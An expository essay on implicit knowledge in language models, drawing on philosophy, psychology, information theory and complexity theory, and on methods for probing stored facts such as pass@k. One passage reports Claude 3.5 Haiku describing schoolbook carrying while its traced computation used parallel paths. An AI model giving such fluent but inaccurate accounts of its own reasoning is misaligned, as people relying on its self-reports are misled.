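# Implicit Knowledge in AI Systems: Why It Is Hard to Access, and Whether the Limit Is One of Principle or of Cost

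## What it means for an AI system to know something it cannot say

Implicit knowledge is information that affects what a person or machine does but that its holder cannot state on request. A cook relies on it to flip an egg. The cook has learned through practice to respond to the feel of the spatula and the egg, mostly without noticing. If someone asks how to do it, the cook can name a few things to watch for and then has to demonstrate. Even a full description might not help, because some of the details mean nothing to someone who has never held the spatula. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is information that its holder can state or use on request with little effort, such as the capital of France.

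Artificial intelligence systems show a similar gap. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text to predict how a text continues, and in doing so picks up methods that no programmer wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older, smaller models. Researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59 and traced the computation inside it. One path estimated the total roughly while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

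Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide, so the two skills developed separately. The trace is incomplete because the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short inputs. But other models also do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark analyzed three mid-sized models and found that each represents numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices.

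Unlike the cook, who notices when something is hard to put into words, the model gave a fluent explanation that was wrong, and nothing in the explanation would have alerted someone relying on it to the error.

### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", it assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

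A single pass through the network produces probabilities for the next token. A separate step, sampling, picks a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A long answer takes thousands of passes.

Each pass uses two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training adjusts the weights little by little to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and every question. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes each input. They differ from input to input and do not outlast the conversation.

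The location of the Eiffel Tower is therefore in the weights before anyone asks about it. Nobody can look it up there as they would in a database, because each fact is spread across many weights, each of which also helps store other facts. When a prompt mentions the tower, the pass turns some of the stored information into activations, the activations determine the probabilities, and sampling picks a word. Information can be lost at any of these steps. The wording of the prompt may fail to call up the fact, or the activations may carry the fact but have little effect on the probabilities. The right answer may also get a probability of 30 per cent, in which case it appears in roughly three attempts out of ten.

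A model can also store information in the text it writes. Later passes read that text, so they can use intermediate results written there. Within a single pass, the model can't write anything down, and the number of layers limits how many steps of computation it can do, though several can still fit. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, looked at how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the network converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February, all in one pass and without writing the 8 or the 14 in the text.

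### The idea in philosophy and psychology

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", referring to practical skill and expert judgement. A wine expert may prefer one bottle to another but be unable to explain why, because the shared vocabulary for wine is much smaller than the range of tastes and smells behind the judgement.

Noam Chomsky reached a related idea from linguistics in 1965. Anyone who speaks a language must in some sense know its grammar. But a speaker who never studied grammar has no concept of an adjectival phrase, so they cannot state the rules and would not recognise them if a linguist read them out. Chomsky placed the rules in a separate subsystem of the mind that introspection does not reach. Both thinkers held that such knowledge is real in a causal sense, meaning that the brain stores it somewhere and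 it drives behaviour. Neither thought it was their job to explain how the brain stores it.

Psychologists then needed ways to show that people had knowledge they could not report. Arthur Reber trained volunteers on strings of letters such as "aaba" and "bba". A small set of artificial rules had generated some of the strings, and the others were random. The volunteers sorted strings into legal and illegal, with feedback after each one, and then judged new strings. Under Reber's method, those who could state the rule they used had explicit knowledge. Others sorted consistently but could not state a rule, or stated one that did not match their answers. Psychologists call what guided these volunteers' choices implicit knowledge.

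Blindsight is a more dramatic case. Some patients with damage to the part of the brain that processes vision insist that they see nothing in part or all of their visual field. When an experimenter presses them to say whether something is there, they are often right, though not very reliably and without the confidence of normal sight. Information from their eyes has reached some part of the brain and can influence a guess, but it does not have its usual range of effects.

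Both methods depend on what counts as asking. Some people can recall a telephone number only with a phone in their hand, or a lock's combination only while turning the dial. A psychologist who accepted only spoken answers, given without the phone or lock at hand, would conclude that these people lack explicit knowledge. Someone who types a single question into a chat window could make the same mistake about a language model.

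Researchers often describe the knowledge in these experiments as non-conscious, meaning that it affects behaviour but the person cannot report it or use it deliberately. The word can apply in this functional sense to a language model whether or not the model feels anything.

### Available and accessible

A person who fails to recall a word from a list may have lost it from memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these cases. The analysis covered 929 high-school students who had heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. The words were grouped by category, and the recording named each category before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered without any cues,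 while the other half had the category names printed on the page.

The category names helped on all nine lists, and on eight of them the difference was statistically significant. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where students with blank lines recalled about 16 words and students with the names about 35, a gain of 126 per cent. Both groups had heard the same recording under the same conditions, so they must on average have stored the same amount, and the students with blank lines must have had the extra words in memory too. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available, meaning stored, but not accessible, meaning that the students could not produce them under the conditions of the test.

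Some of the extra words could have been guesses, because anyone who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest significant difference, where students given the category names wrote about three more words each than the others. Based on how often people name those words when they hear the category, guessing would account for less than a fifth of one word, and the actual gain in correct words was ten times that. With or without the names, students who remembered anything from a category remembered an average of 2.32 words from it. Those without the names recalled fewer words overall because they missed more categories entirely.

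Accessibility also varies even when the cues stay the same. Koriat (2000) points out that someone who can't recall a name now may remember it later, or may recognize it at once in a list. In a 1967 experiment that Koriat describes, people studied a list of words and took three recall tests in a row, and only about half of the words came up in all three.

The same reasoning applies more cleanly to language models. Two groups of students may not have stored exactly the same words, but a model has exactly the same weights when it receives two different prompts. If the second prompt draws out a fact that the first one missed, the fact was available both times. As before, the exception is guessing. If a prompt contains the answer or makes it easy to guess, a correct response does not show that the model had stored it.

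### Whether a network knows anything

All of this assumes that the network contains something that deserves to be called knowledge. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may only be reproducing a familiar string, and correct outputs alone don't rule this out. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean cat, but it may fit the rule that slitted pupils mean cat just as well. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem against Chomsky in 1970. Many sets of grammatical rules fit what a speaker says, and if the speaker represents none of them explicitly, it is unclear what could make one set the one that actually guides the speaker.

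Another philosopher, Martin Davies, proposed an answer for neural networks in 1990. In his sense, tacit knowledge of a rule is more than behaviour that matches the rule, but less than a rule written out in a database. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

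Semantic description requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do. Causal systematicity, the central condition, requires that a single internal mechanism be responsible for the right answer to all the different sentences that express one fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by damaging them, because damage to the shared mechanism changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while damage to one memorised entry changes only one. This also answers Quine's worry, since two rules that predict the same behaviour can predict different results when somebody interferes with the network. The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires that inputs with the same meaning share some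 physical property that steers them all to the common mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations lack syntactic structure. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will process them all, and causal systematicity is lost as well. He thought descriptions in terms of tacit knowledge could be at most approximately true of such networks.

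Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. Modern language models place words with similar meanings close together in embedding space, and this closeness can replace the identical pattern Davies required, so long as the model processes nearby inputs similarly. Her main evidence that models do this is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled its activations until it no longer answered a factual question correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP parts in the middle layers mattered most. They then rewrote weights in one of these parts so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location in response to paraphrases as well as the original sentence, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

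The word "mostly" matters here because some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or also affected other facts. Budding notes that a later replication by Peter Hase and colleagues got similar results by editing other places, so the tracing method may not find where a fact is stored. She calls the evidence preliminary.

Work on newer models has strengthened the case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers at Anthropic replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that questions about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activate the same core representations. In Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire found a single addition module in layer 18 that handles plain sums, days of the week and months of the year. Goodfire's researchers could change the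 month in the answer by altering the module's output, but they had to push the activations far beyond their natural size, and they describe their account as incomplete.

The remaining disagreement between Davies and Budding is mostly about how much approximation to accept. Budding's looser standard seems good enough for finding out why a network does not express a piece of knowledge. If tampering with one mechanism changes a whole family of answers in the predicted way, there is something in the network to look for. This does not show that the network has beliefs or understands what a capital is, and Budding leaves that debate aside.

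Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also differs from implicit knowledge. His conditions concern the structure behind an answer, not whether the system can state what it knows. GPT-J's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is may meet all of them, but that knowledge is explicit because the model names the city when asked. Claude's method of addition is implicit because the model's own description of it is wrong.

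### Why knowledge stays implicit

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring how explicit information is by the computation needed to extract it. He also lists three explanations for knowledge that is hard to put into words.

One explanation is that the knowledge may sit in a part of the system that does not communicate directly with the parts that handle language, as Chomsky supposed for grammar. This needs adjusting for a language model, because all of its output is words. The mechanism that produces "95" evidently contributes to the model's answer but not to its account of how it got there. For a model, the question is which internal representations reach its workspace, the small set that it can report, control and reason with.

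A system may also be unable to say what it knows because turning the stored information into words takes more processing than it can do in reasonable time. The sentence "Police police police police police" is grammatical English, and every reader knows the word and the rules involved, but most people have to work hard to extract the meaning. People likewise see many consequences of their beliefs only after they have had time to think.

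The last explanation is shallow encoding, where the system has stored the information in a form that depends too much on other representations it cannot currently reach. Experiments on priming may show this in people. Volunteers put a list of words into alphabetical order, without knowing that their memory of it will be tested. Later they see words and invented non-words for about a twentieth of a second each and have to tell which are real. They do better on words from the list, but the advantage shrinks greatly if the words appear in a different font, size or colour. Some psychologists conclude that priming reflects an early stage of processing, before the word has been encoded deeply enough for explicit recall. Others take the same result as evidence of two separate memory systems in the brain, which would make location the explanation. Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell which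 of Kirsh's explanations is right.

### Four answers to the question of access

When an AI system has knowledge it does not express, the question of how hard that knowledge is to extract has four possible answers. More than one can be true of the same case.

Access is *partial* if only some of the knowledge comes out, or if it comes out only under some conditions. The student who recalls 16 words from a list of 48 has partial access, and so does the blindsight patient who guesses well but not reliably.

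The barrier is *a matter of compute* if the system has what it needs and would produce the answer with more processing, such as more reasoning steps or more attempts. This is Kirsh's explanation from distance, and it makes the question one of how much processing the answer requires.

A barrier is *temporary* if it holds now but some feasible change would remove it. That change could be further training or better tools for reading the network from outside. Further training changes the model's weights, so the system that can state the knowledge is not quite the one that could not, and the training may have added the knowledge rather than uncovered it. Better tools leave the model unchanged and still unable to state the knowledge itself, but they let its users extract it.

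A barrier is *principled* if no feasible amount of computation, training or better tools would remove it. None of Kirsh's three explanations by itself establishes such a barrier. Engineers can retrain a network, although nobody can rewire a speaker's grammar, and distance becomes a principled barrier only when the processing required is infeasible. Budding describes a possible stronger case, in which a structure would guide the system's behaviour but no one could describe it in meaningful terms, even in principle. She adds that this depends partly on the describer's vocabulary, since a structure that can't be described in everyday language may be easy to describe in technical language. Some attempts to extract knowledge also fail because the system never stored it.

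Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding shows how the answers combine. Asking the model how it adds did not reveal the method. Anthropic's tools recovered part of it, though using them takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words. For an outside observer, then, the barrier is partial and, if the tools keep improving, temporary. Better tools for reading the network would not settle whether further training could get the model to report the two paths itself.

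## How to state what counts as access and what it costs

Whether an AI system's knowledge is accessible depends on what exactly someone wants to know, who is trying to find out, and how much work they can put in. The model itself may be trying, as when it has to describe how it adds. So may a user who can only type questions and read the replies, or an examiner who has the weights and can run any program on them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition was studied, only the examiners found any of the method it actually uses.

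The experiments with word lists showed that people, too, can access some of what they know only under certain conditions. In *Fragmentation and information access*, the philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that a list of the information a person has therefore can't explain what that person does. They propose instead an "access table", which pairs each purpose or way of asking with the information the person can use for it. A similar table for a language model would need a row for each way of questioning or examining the model, and some way to compare the resources each method requires.

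### Measuring explicitness by computation

The effort of access can be measured in computation. Kirsh counts information as more explicit the less computation it takes to extract. His example is the number five written as "5", "the fifth root of 3125" and "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125". Anyone who can read numerals gets the number from "5" at once. Checking that 5 is the fifth root of 3125 takes four multiplications, and checking the 17th root takes sixteen, with numbers that grow to twelve digits. The number is therefore less explicit in the second expression than in the first, and least explicit in the third.

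The ranking depends on the reader and the method. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 up to the 17th can recall the answer, so for them the longest expression is almost as explicit as the numeral. Someone who knows that the root is a whole number can skip the multiplying. A power that ends in 5 can only come from a number that ends in 5, and a twelve-digit number is too small to be the 17th power of 10 or anything larger, so the root must be 5. Finding the 17th root this way takes no more work than finding the fifth. A figure for the work of extracting something therefore means little unless we also state what the reader has memorised and which method they use.

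Kirsh (1990) also drew a line on this scale, tying explicit representation to what a reader can extract in constant time, meaning within a fixed number of steps however long the message is. Hadley (1995), in *The “explicit-implicit” distinction*, objected that this rule is far too strict because it would exclude almost every sentence of ordinary language. The objection seems right. Longer sentences take longer to read, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them, and the rule would imply that even "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" does not explicitly represent where the tower is, which is wrong. Kirsh could cap the length of the message, but then even a very slow procedure would finish within some fixed number of steps, and the rule would exclude hardly anything.

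Hadley's objection applies to drawing a line between explicit and implicit knowledge, not to ranking knowledge on a scale of explicitness. A long sentence can be slightly less explicit than a short one and still belong to the same category. In practice, it is enough to choose a budget that suits the task and state it.

Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) makes a different objection, that Kirsh and others who define explicitness by ease of access confuse access with representation. Their definition does not distinguish information a system could easily retrieve from information it is using now. In a language model, this is roughly the difference between a fact in the weights and the same fact in the activations while the model answers a question about it. Steiner allows that ease of access may be a good criterion for when a system explicitly *knows* something, which is the question at issue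 when a model fails to produce an answer. But given his distinction, anyone making a claim about access should state whether the information has to come from the weights or is already in the activations.

### Usable information

Kirsh measures how much computation it takes to extract a given piece of information. One can instead start with limited means of extraction and measure, in bits, how much information they yield. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines this quantity in terms of prediction. Let Y be what someone wants to know, X the data they receive, and V the set of decoders they may use. A decoder takes the data and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. It can also receive no data, in which case it has to rely on how common each value is.

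The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the true value. Certainty in the right answer costs 0 bits, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter costs 2. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can reach without the data, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach with the data. The usable information that X carries about Y is the difference:

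I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues require that the decoders be able to ignore the data, so the result is never negative. If V, the set of allowed decoders, includes every function, however slow to compute, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. This is the standard measure in information theory, and it sets no limit on computation.

An encrypted message shows the difference between the two measures. Let Y be a one-bit message, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let X consist of a public key and the encryption of Y under that key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting quickly requires the matching secret key. The encryption must include some random digits, or an eavesdropper could encrypt a 0 and a 1 and see which result matches. Let V be the set of programs that run in a reasonable time and have no secret key built in.

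Without the data X, a decoder can do no better than give each value a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the encryption is sound, seeing X doesn't noticeably help, so H_V(Y|X) is also 1 bit and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If X also includes the secret key, a decoder can decrypt the message and give the true value a probability of 1. H_V(Y|X) then falls to 0, and the usable information rises to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases, because someone with unlimited time could try every possible secret key until one fitted.

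A result of 0 can also mean that there is nothing to find. Suppose the sender tosses a coin in private, flips the bit if the coin lands heads, and never reveals the toss. The received bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message was. The Shannon information is also 0, and no amount of computing will recover the message without the result of the toss.

Decryption raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1. It can't raise the Shannon information, because no computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y (the data processing inequality). Shannon's measure is defined for a reader who can do any computation, so doing some of it in advance makes no difference. Usable information depends on what the decoders in V can compute, which is limited, so processing X in advance can increase it.

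The same thing happens without any encryption. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A decoder that can only add up a fixed score for each switch will never predict the lamp better than chance, so the two positions carry 0 usable bits for it. If they are replaced with a single number that is 1 when the positions differ and 0 when they match, the same decoder gets the full bit. Earlier layers of a neural network can recode information for later layers in a similar way. Activations in a late layer can't contain more information about what a photograph shows than the photograph does, but a simple decoder may get far more out of them.

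Researchers estimate usable information by training decoders. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one copy of a model to predict labels from texts and another to predict them from a blank input, then compare their average penalties on examples that neither has seen. They also score single examples. If a decoder gives the right answer a probability of one half without the text and one quarter with it, the score for that example is −1 bit, because the text made the decoder's prediction worse. On their three datasets, predictions tended to be wrong when the score was below about half a bit.

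These estimates depend on how well the decoder was trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass through the training data, the estimated usable information had fallen to its lowest point for all four, though their accuracy had hardly dropped, because the models began assigning lower probability to the right answers before they began getting them wrong. A low estimate may therefore reflect poor training, and a better decoder from the same set would have extracted more information.

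### Budgets for a language model

*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's explicit and implicit knowledge relative to a fixed computation budget. Explicit knowledge is the set of questions and tasks that the model answers correctly, with sufficiently high probability, by generating text. Implicit knowledge is the set that some algorithm can answer within the budget, given access to the probabilities that the model assigns to any text. Generating text is one way of using those probabilities, so implicit knowledge under this definition includes all explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge in the usual sense is what remains without the explicit part.

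Explicit knowledge in this sense depends on how someone samples from the model and how many attempts they allow, so it can change while the weights stay the same. Training can change it too. For example, after safety training a model may refuse a question it used to answer.

An algorithm with access to a model's token probabilities can compute things that no prompt asks for. The simplest is the log probability of a whole sentence, which is the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability given everything before it. The model uses these token probabilities every time it writes, but it generally can't state the total when asked. The algorithm can also judge a statement by comparing its probability after "The following statement is true" with its probability after "The following statement is false".

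According to Hongler and colleagues, a user who sees only generated text can't recover the number either, because a sentence with probability P appears about once in every 1/P attempts. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one quarter, has a total probability of about one in a trillion, so the user would need about a trillion attempts to see it once. They conclude that direct access to the probabilities is different in kind from access to generated text.

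That conclusion depends on what the user is allowed to do. If the user can write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, they can estimate the probability of each token separately. About 400 draws for each of the 20 tokens would typically put the estimate for the whole sequence within a factor of two of the true value. Many chat services don't allow this, but some other ways of using a model do.

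| Who wants the sentence's probability | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| User who must start every attempt from the question | about 10¹² attempts to see it once | about 10²⁴ attempts |
| User who can supply the beginning of the reply | about 8,000 draws of one token | about 16,000 draws |
| Someone who can read the probabilities | add 20 numbers | add 40 numbers |

They are all dealing with the same model and the same number, but saying only that the model "implicitly knows" how probable the sentence is would not tell any of them what to expect.

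The definition of implicit knowledge also has a loophole, because the algorithm may compute the answer itself. With a large enough budget, it can answer 36 + 59 without consulting the model, and the answer would still count as the model's implicit knowledge. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses an extreme version of this. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall plays chess under a suitable interpretation, one that labels its states as chess positions and good moves. Aaronson replies that working out the labels would almost certainly mean solving the chess problem, so the waterfall would contribute nothing. To avoid crediting the waterfall, we have to require that the procedure translating between its states and chess be too weak to play chess by itself.

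Anyone who extracts knowledge from a network must likewise show what their decoder achieves without the network. Usable information is calculated in a similar way, by subtracting what a decoder can predict without the data. The score for hidden knowledge also relies on a comparison, since it measures the knowledge that a model's activations reveal beyond its output probabilities.

### Knowing everything that follows

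Almost everything counts as known if there is no limit on computation. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, describes the standard logical model of knowledge, in which you know a fact if it is true in every situation you consider possible. Any logical consequence of what you know is also true in all those situations, so you know it too, however long the derivation. Under this model, anyone who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. It applies to any person or machine with limited time, including an eavesdropper who can't factor large numbers.

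One repair is to include the reasoning procedure in the description of the knower. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, give each agent some data and an algorithm. For a given claim, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "No" means that the agent does not know the claim to be true and "?" means that the algorithm couldn't settle the matter. The agent knows a claim explicitly if the answer is "Yes", and implicitly if the claim holds in every situation that fits the agent's information. An algorithm can return "Yes" by mistake, so explicit knowledge counts as real knowledge only if the algorithm is sound, meaning that it gives no wrong answers. A sound algorithm can still be useless, because one that always returns "?" never gives a wrong answer.

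Halpern and colleagues apply this to two people who receive the same encrypted message, only one of whom has the key. The one with the key knows the content explicitly, while the other knows it only implicitly, and this implicit knowledge "would probably be of no practical use". They add that the key can count as part of the data or as part of the algorithm, which correspond to X and V in the notation of usable information. The result is the same either way, but a claim about access has to include the key in one of them. When an examiner uses labelled examples to read a network, those examples, like the key, are part of the examiner's means.

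Access also requires more than the existence of a suitable algorithm. For any yes-or-no question, either the program that always prints "Yes" or the program that always prints "No" is right, and anyone can run both. You have the answer only if you know which program to trust. Halpern and colleagues therefore count an algorithm as the agent's own only if it is part of the agent's current state. Usable information has no such requirement, since it depends on the best decoder in V whether or not anybody can find it.

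Finding a decoder can take far more resources than running it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the suggestion that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist even though finding it would take impossibly long. For a trained network, the search might mean collecting labelled examples and training many decoders, and an estimate of the resources needed for access should include that work too.

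### When more compute is more than a detail

Whether it is fair to say that a system needs "merely" more compute to produce an answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one method needs n² steps for a problem of size n, another needs 2ⁿ, and a computer does a billion steps a second. At size 50, the n² method finishes in a few millionths of a second and the 2ⁿ method takes 13 days. At size 100, the n² method is still practically instant, but the 2ⁿ method takes about 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle problems about 32 times as large with the n² method, but with the 2ⁿ method it could only increase the problem size by about 10.

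Computer scientists call a cost polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. Aaronson argues that this gap is so wide that it amounts to a difference in kind. The line between polynomial and exponential cost survives most changes of machine, whereas a factor of two in speed may depend only on the machine's design. Distinguishing only between a finite and an infinite number of steps is too coarse, since it puts a search that would outlast the Sun in the same class as one that takes a second. A polynomial procedure that calls another polynomial procedure is also still polynomial. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* similarly uses polynomial time as an example of what could make explicit knowledge "feasible".

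Someone may be able to answer one question quickly but not another with the same content. You can check in your head that 43 × 37 is 1591, because (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. Most people can't quickly find the prime factors of 1591, although the answer is again 43 and 37. Aaronson, who takes the example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, explains that someone can know a fast method for multiplying numbers of any size without knowing one for factoring them. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The best factoring method he could cite in 2011 takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which is slower than 2ⁿ but much faster than any polynomial.

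Usable information also reflects this asymmetry. Xu and colleagues consider functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe that multiplying large primes is one example. If V contains only fast decoders, the input of such a function carries far more usable information about the output than the output carries about the input.

Mathematicians rely on something like this distinction when they call a number known. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2 to the power of 43,112,609, minus 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually, yet nobody would have called it a known prime. Aaronson suggests the difference is that mathematicians had a fast way to write out the digits of the record prime but no comparably fast method proven to find the next one.

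The argument from growth has some weak points. A single question has a fixed size, so the number of steps needed to answer it doesn't grow. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard, for example, would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is technically a constant. An algorithm that takes n to the power of 10,000 steps is polynomial but hopeless, while an exponential one with a base barely above 1 could be quite manageable. Some algorithms also grow at rates between polynomial and exponential. Aaronson concedes all this and replies that such cases have turned out to be rare in practice. That is a reasonable basis for a first guess about a model, but anyone planning an examination also needs to know how much computation it will take at the size they care about.

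The right family can be hard to choose, too. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs both to a family that people find hard, whether a given large number is composite, and to one they find trivial, whether a large number ending in 0 is composite. A person answers at once if they notice the final 0 and may struggle if they don't. A prompt that points out the 0 adds no computing power, but it lets the reader use an easier method.

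Many problems take exponential time only by the methods found so far. Researchers have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for chess on boards of any size, but there was no such proof for factoring when Aaronson wrote, so a new algorithm could have removed the barrier. The barrier to accessing an AI system's knowledge is a matter of compute if a method takes polynomial time and the amount is manageable. If every known method takes exponential time, it is a barrier for now. It is a barrier of principle only if there is a proof that every method is infeasible at the relevant size. Researchers have hardness results of varying strength for some questions about neural networks.

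### A template for access claims

A usable claim about access can take this form:

*Starting from [the data], [this party], with [these methods and this prior knowledge], can get [this information] with [this reliability]. Finding the method costs [this much] and each use costs [this much], which grows [at this rate] with [this measure of size].*

The claim should also include what the same party could get without the model.

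For Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, the filled-in template would read roughly as follows: researchers with Anthropic's tracing tools can recover part of the model's method from its activations on a short sum, with up to a few hours of work per prompt. The entries for reliability, the work needed to develop the tools, and how fast the work grows are still blank. Without the growth rate, success with a two-digit sum gives little idea of how much work it would take to trace how the model summarises a long document.

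## Asking again in other words, with hints and with many attempts

Someone who can only type questions and read the replies can still rephrase the question, reverse it, supply the passage from which the model probably learned the fact, offer a list of possible answers, give the first letter of the answer, or ask the same question twenty times. A recall failure occurs when the plain question gets a wrong answer or none, but other tests show that the model has stored the fact.

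Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied all of these tests except the hint to the same set of facts, a benchmark they call WikiProfile. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. With this fact as the example, the tests look like this:

| Test | Example | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
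|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same question in casual language | The first wording was the obstacle | The fact may be missing, or hard to reach in any wording |
| Reversal | Which band did Paterson form with them? | The model can get from the bassist to the band | The model may still get from the band to the bassist |
| Original context | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before his name | The model has stored the fact, or can guess it from the passage | The fact is probably missing or very weakly stored |
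| Multiple choice | Paterson and three other musicians | The model can tell the right answer from these wrong ones | The model has little usable information about the answer |
| Partial hint | His name begins with B | The hint and what the model has stored are enough together | The hint may be too weak |
| Repeated sampling | The plain question, 20 times | The right answer has a noticeable probability | The probability is low, but perhaps not zero |

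### What repeated attempts can show

Because a model samples its words, one wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the right one. The usual measure of what more attempts would reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

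pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 10 per cent of draws. A set of 10 draws will miss it 35 per cent of the time, and a set of 20 will miss it 12 per cent of the time. If the model gives the right answer on 15 per cent of draws, a set of 20 will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 draws as a practical compromise for their experiments on how models find words.

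The same arithmetic limits what a run of failures can prove. At a success rate of 14 per cent, twenty misses in a row still happen about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95 per cent standard, twenty misses rule out only rates above about 14 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 misses. In general, the number of draws needed is about 3 divided by the rate. About 30 draws will usually find an answer that comes up one time in ten, but an answer that comes up one time in a billion would take about 3 billion, which is impractical. For some questions, even 1,000 attempts never produce a right answer that the model's activations favour.

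In practice nobody knows p and it has to be estimated. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the standard method to a paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The examiner draws n answers, counts the c correct ones, and works out what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 20 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 15,504 groups of five, and 8,568 of these contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is estimated at 45 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 10 per cent into the simpler formula gives 41 per cent. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that the simpler formula is biased. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no method can estimate pass@k without bias from fewer than k answers,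 so 20 answers can't give an unbiased figure for pass@100.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. A model that guessed the month a treaty was signed at random each time would have an 82 per cent chance of being right at least once in twenty attempts. Pass@k is more informative when there are many possible answers, as with names, but it still assumes that someone can pick out the right one. A user who doesn't know the answer may have no way to choose among twenty candidates.

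### Stored facts that ordinary questions miss

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts, each with ten tasks. Calderon and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, select the facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and write the questions. They discarded a fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to any of its questions. They tested 13 models, drawing eight answers to every task, both with and without thinking (text that a model generates before it answers). A model passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

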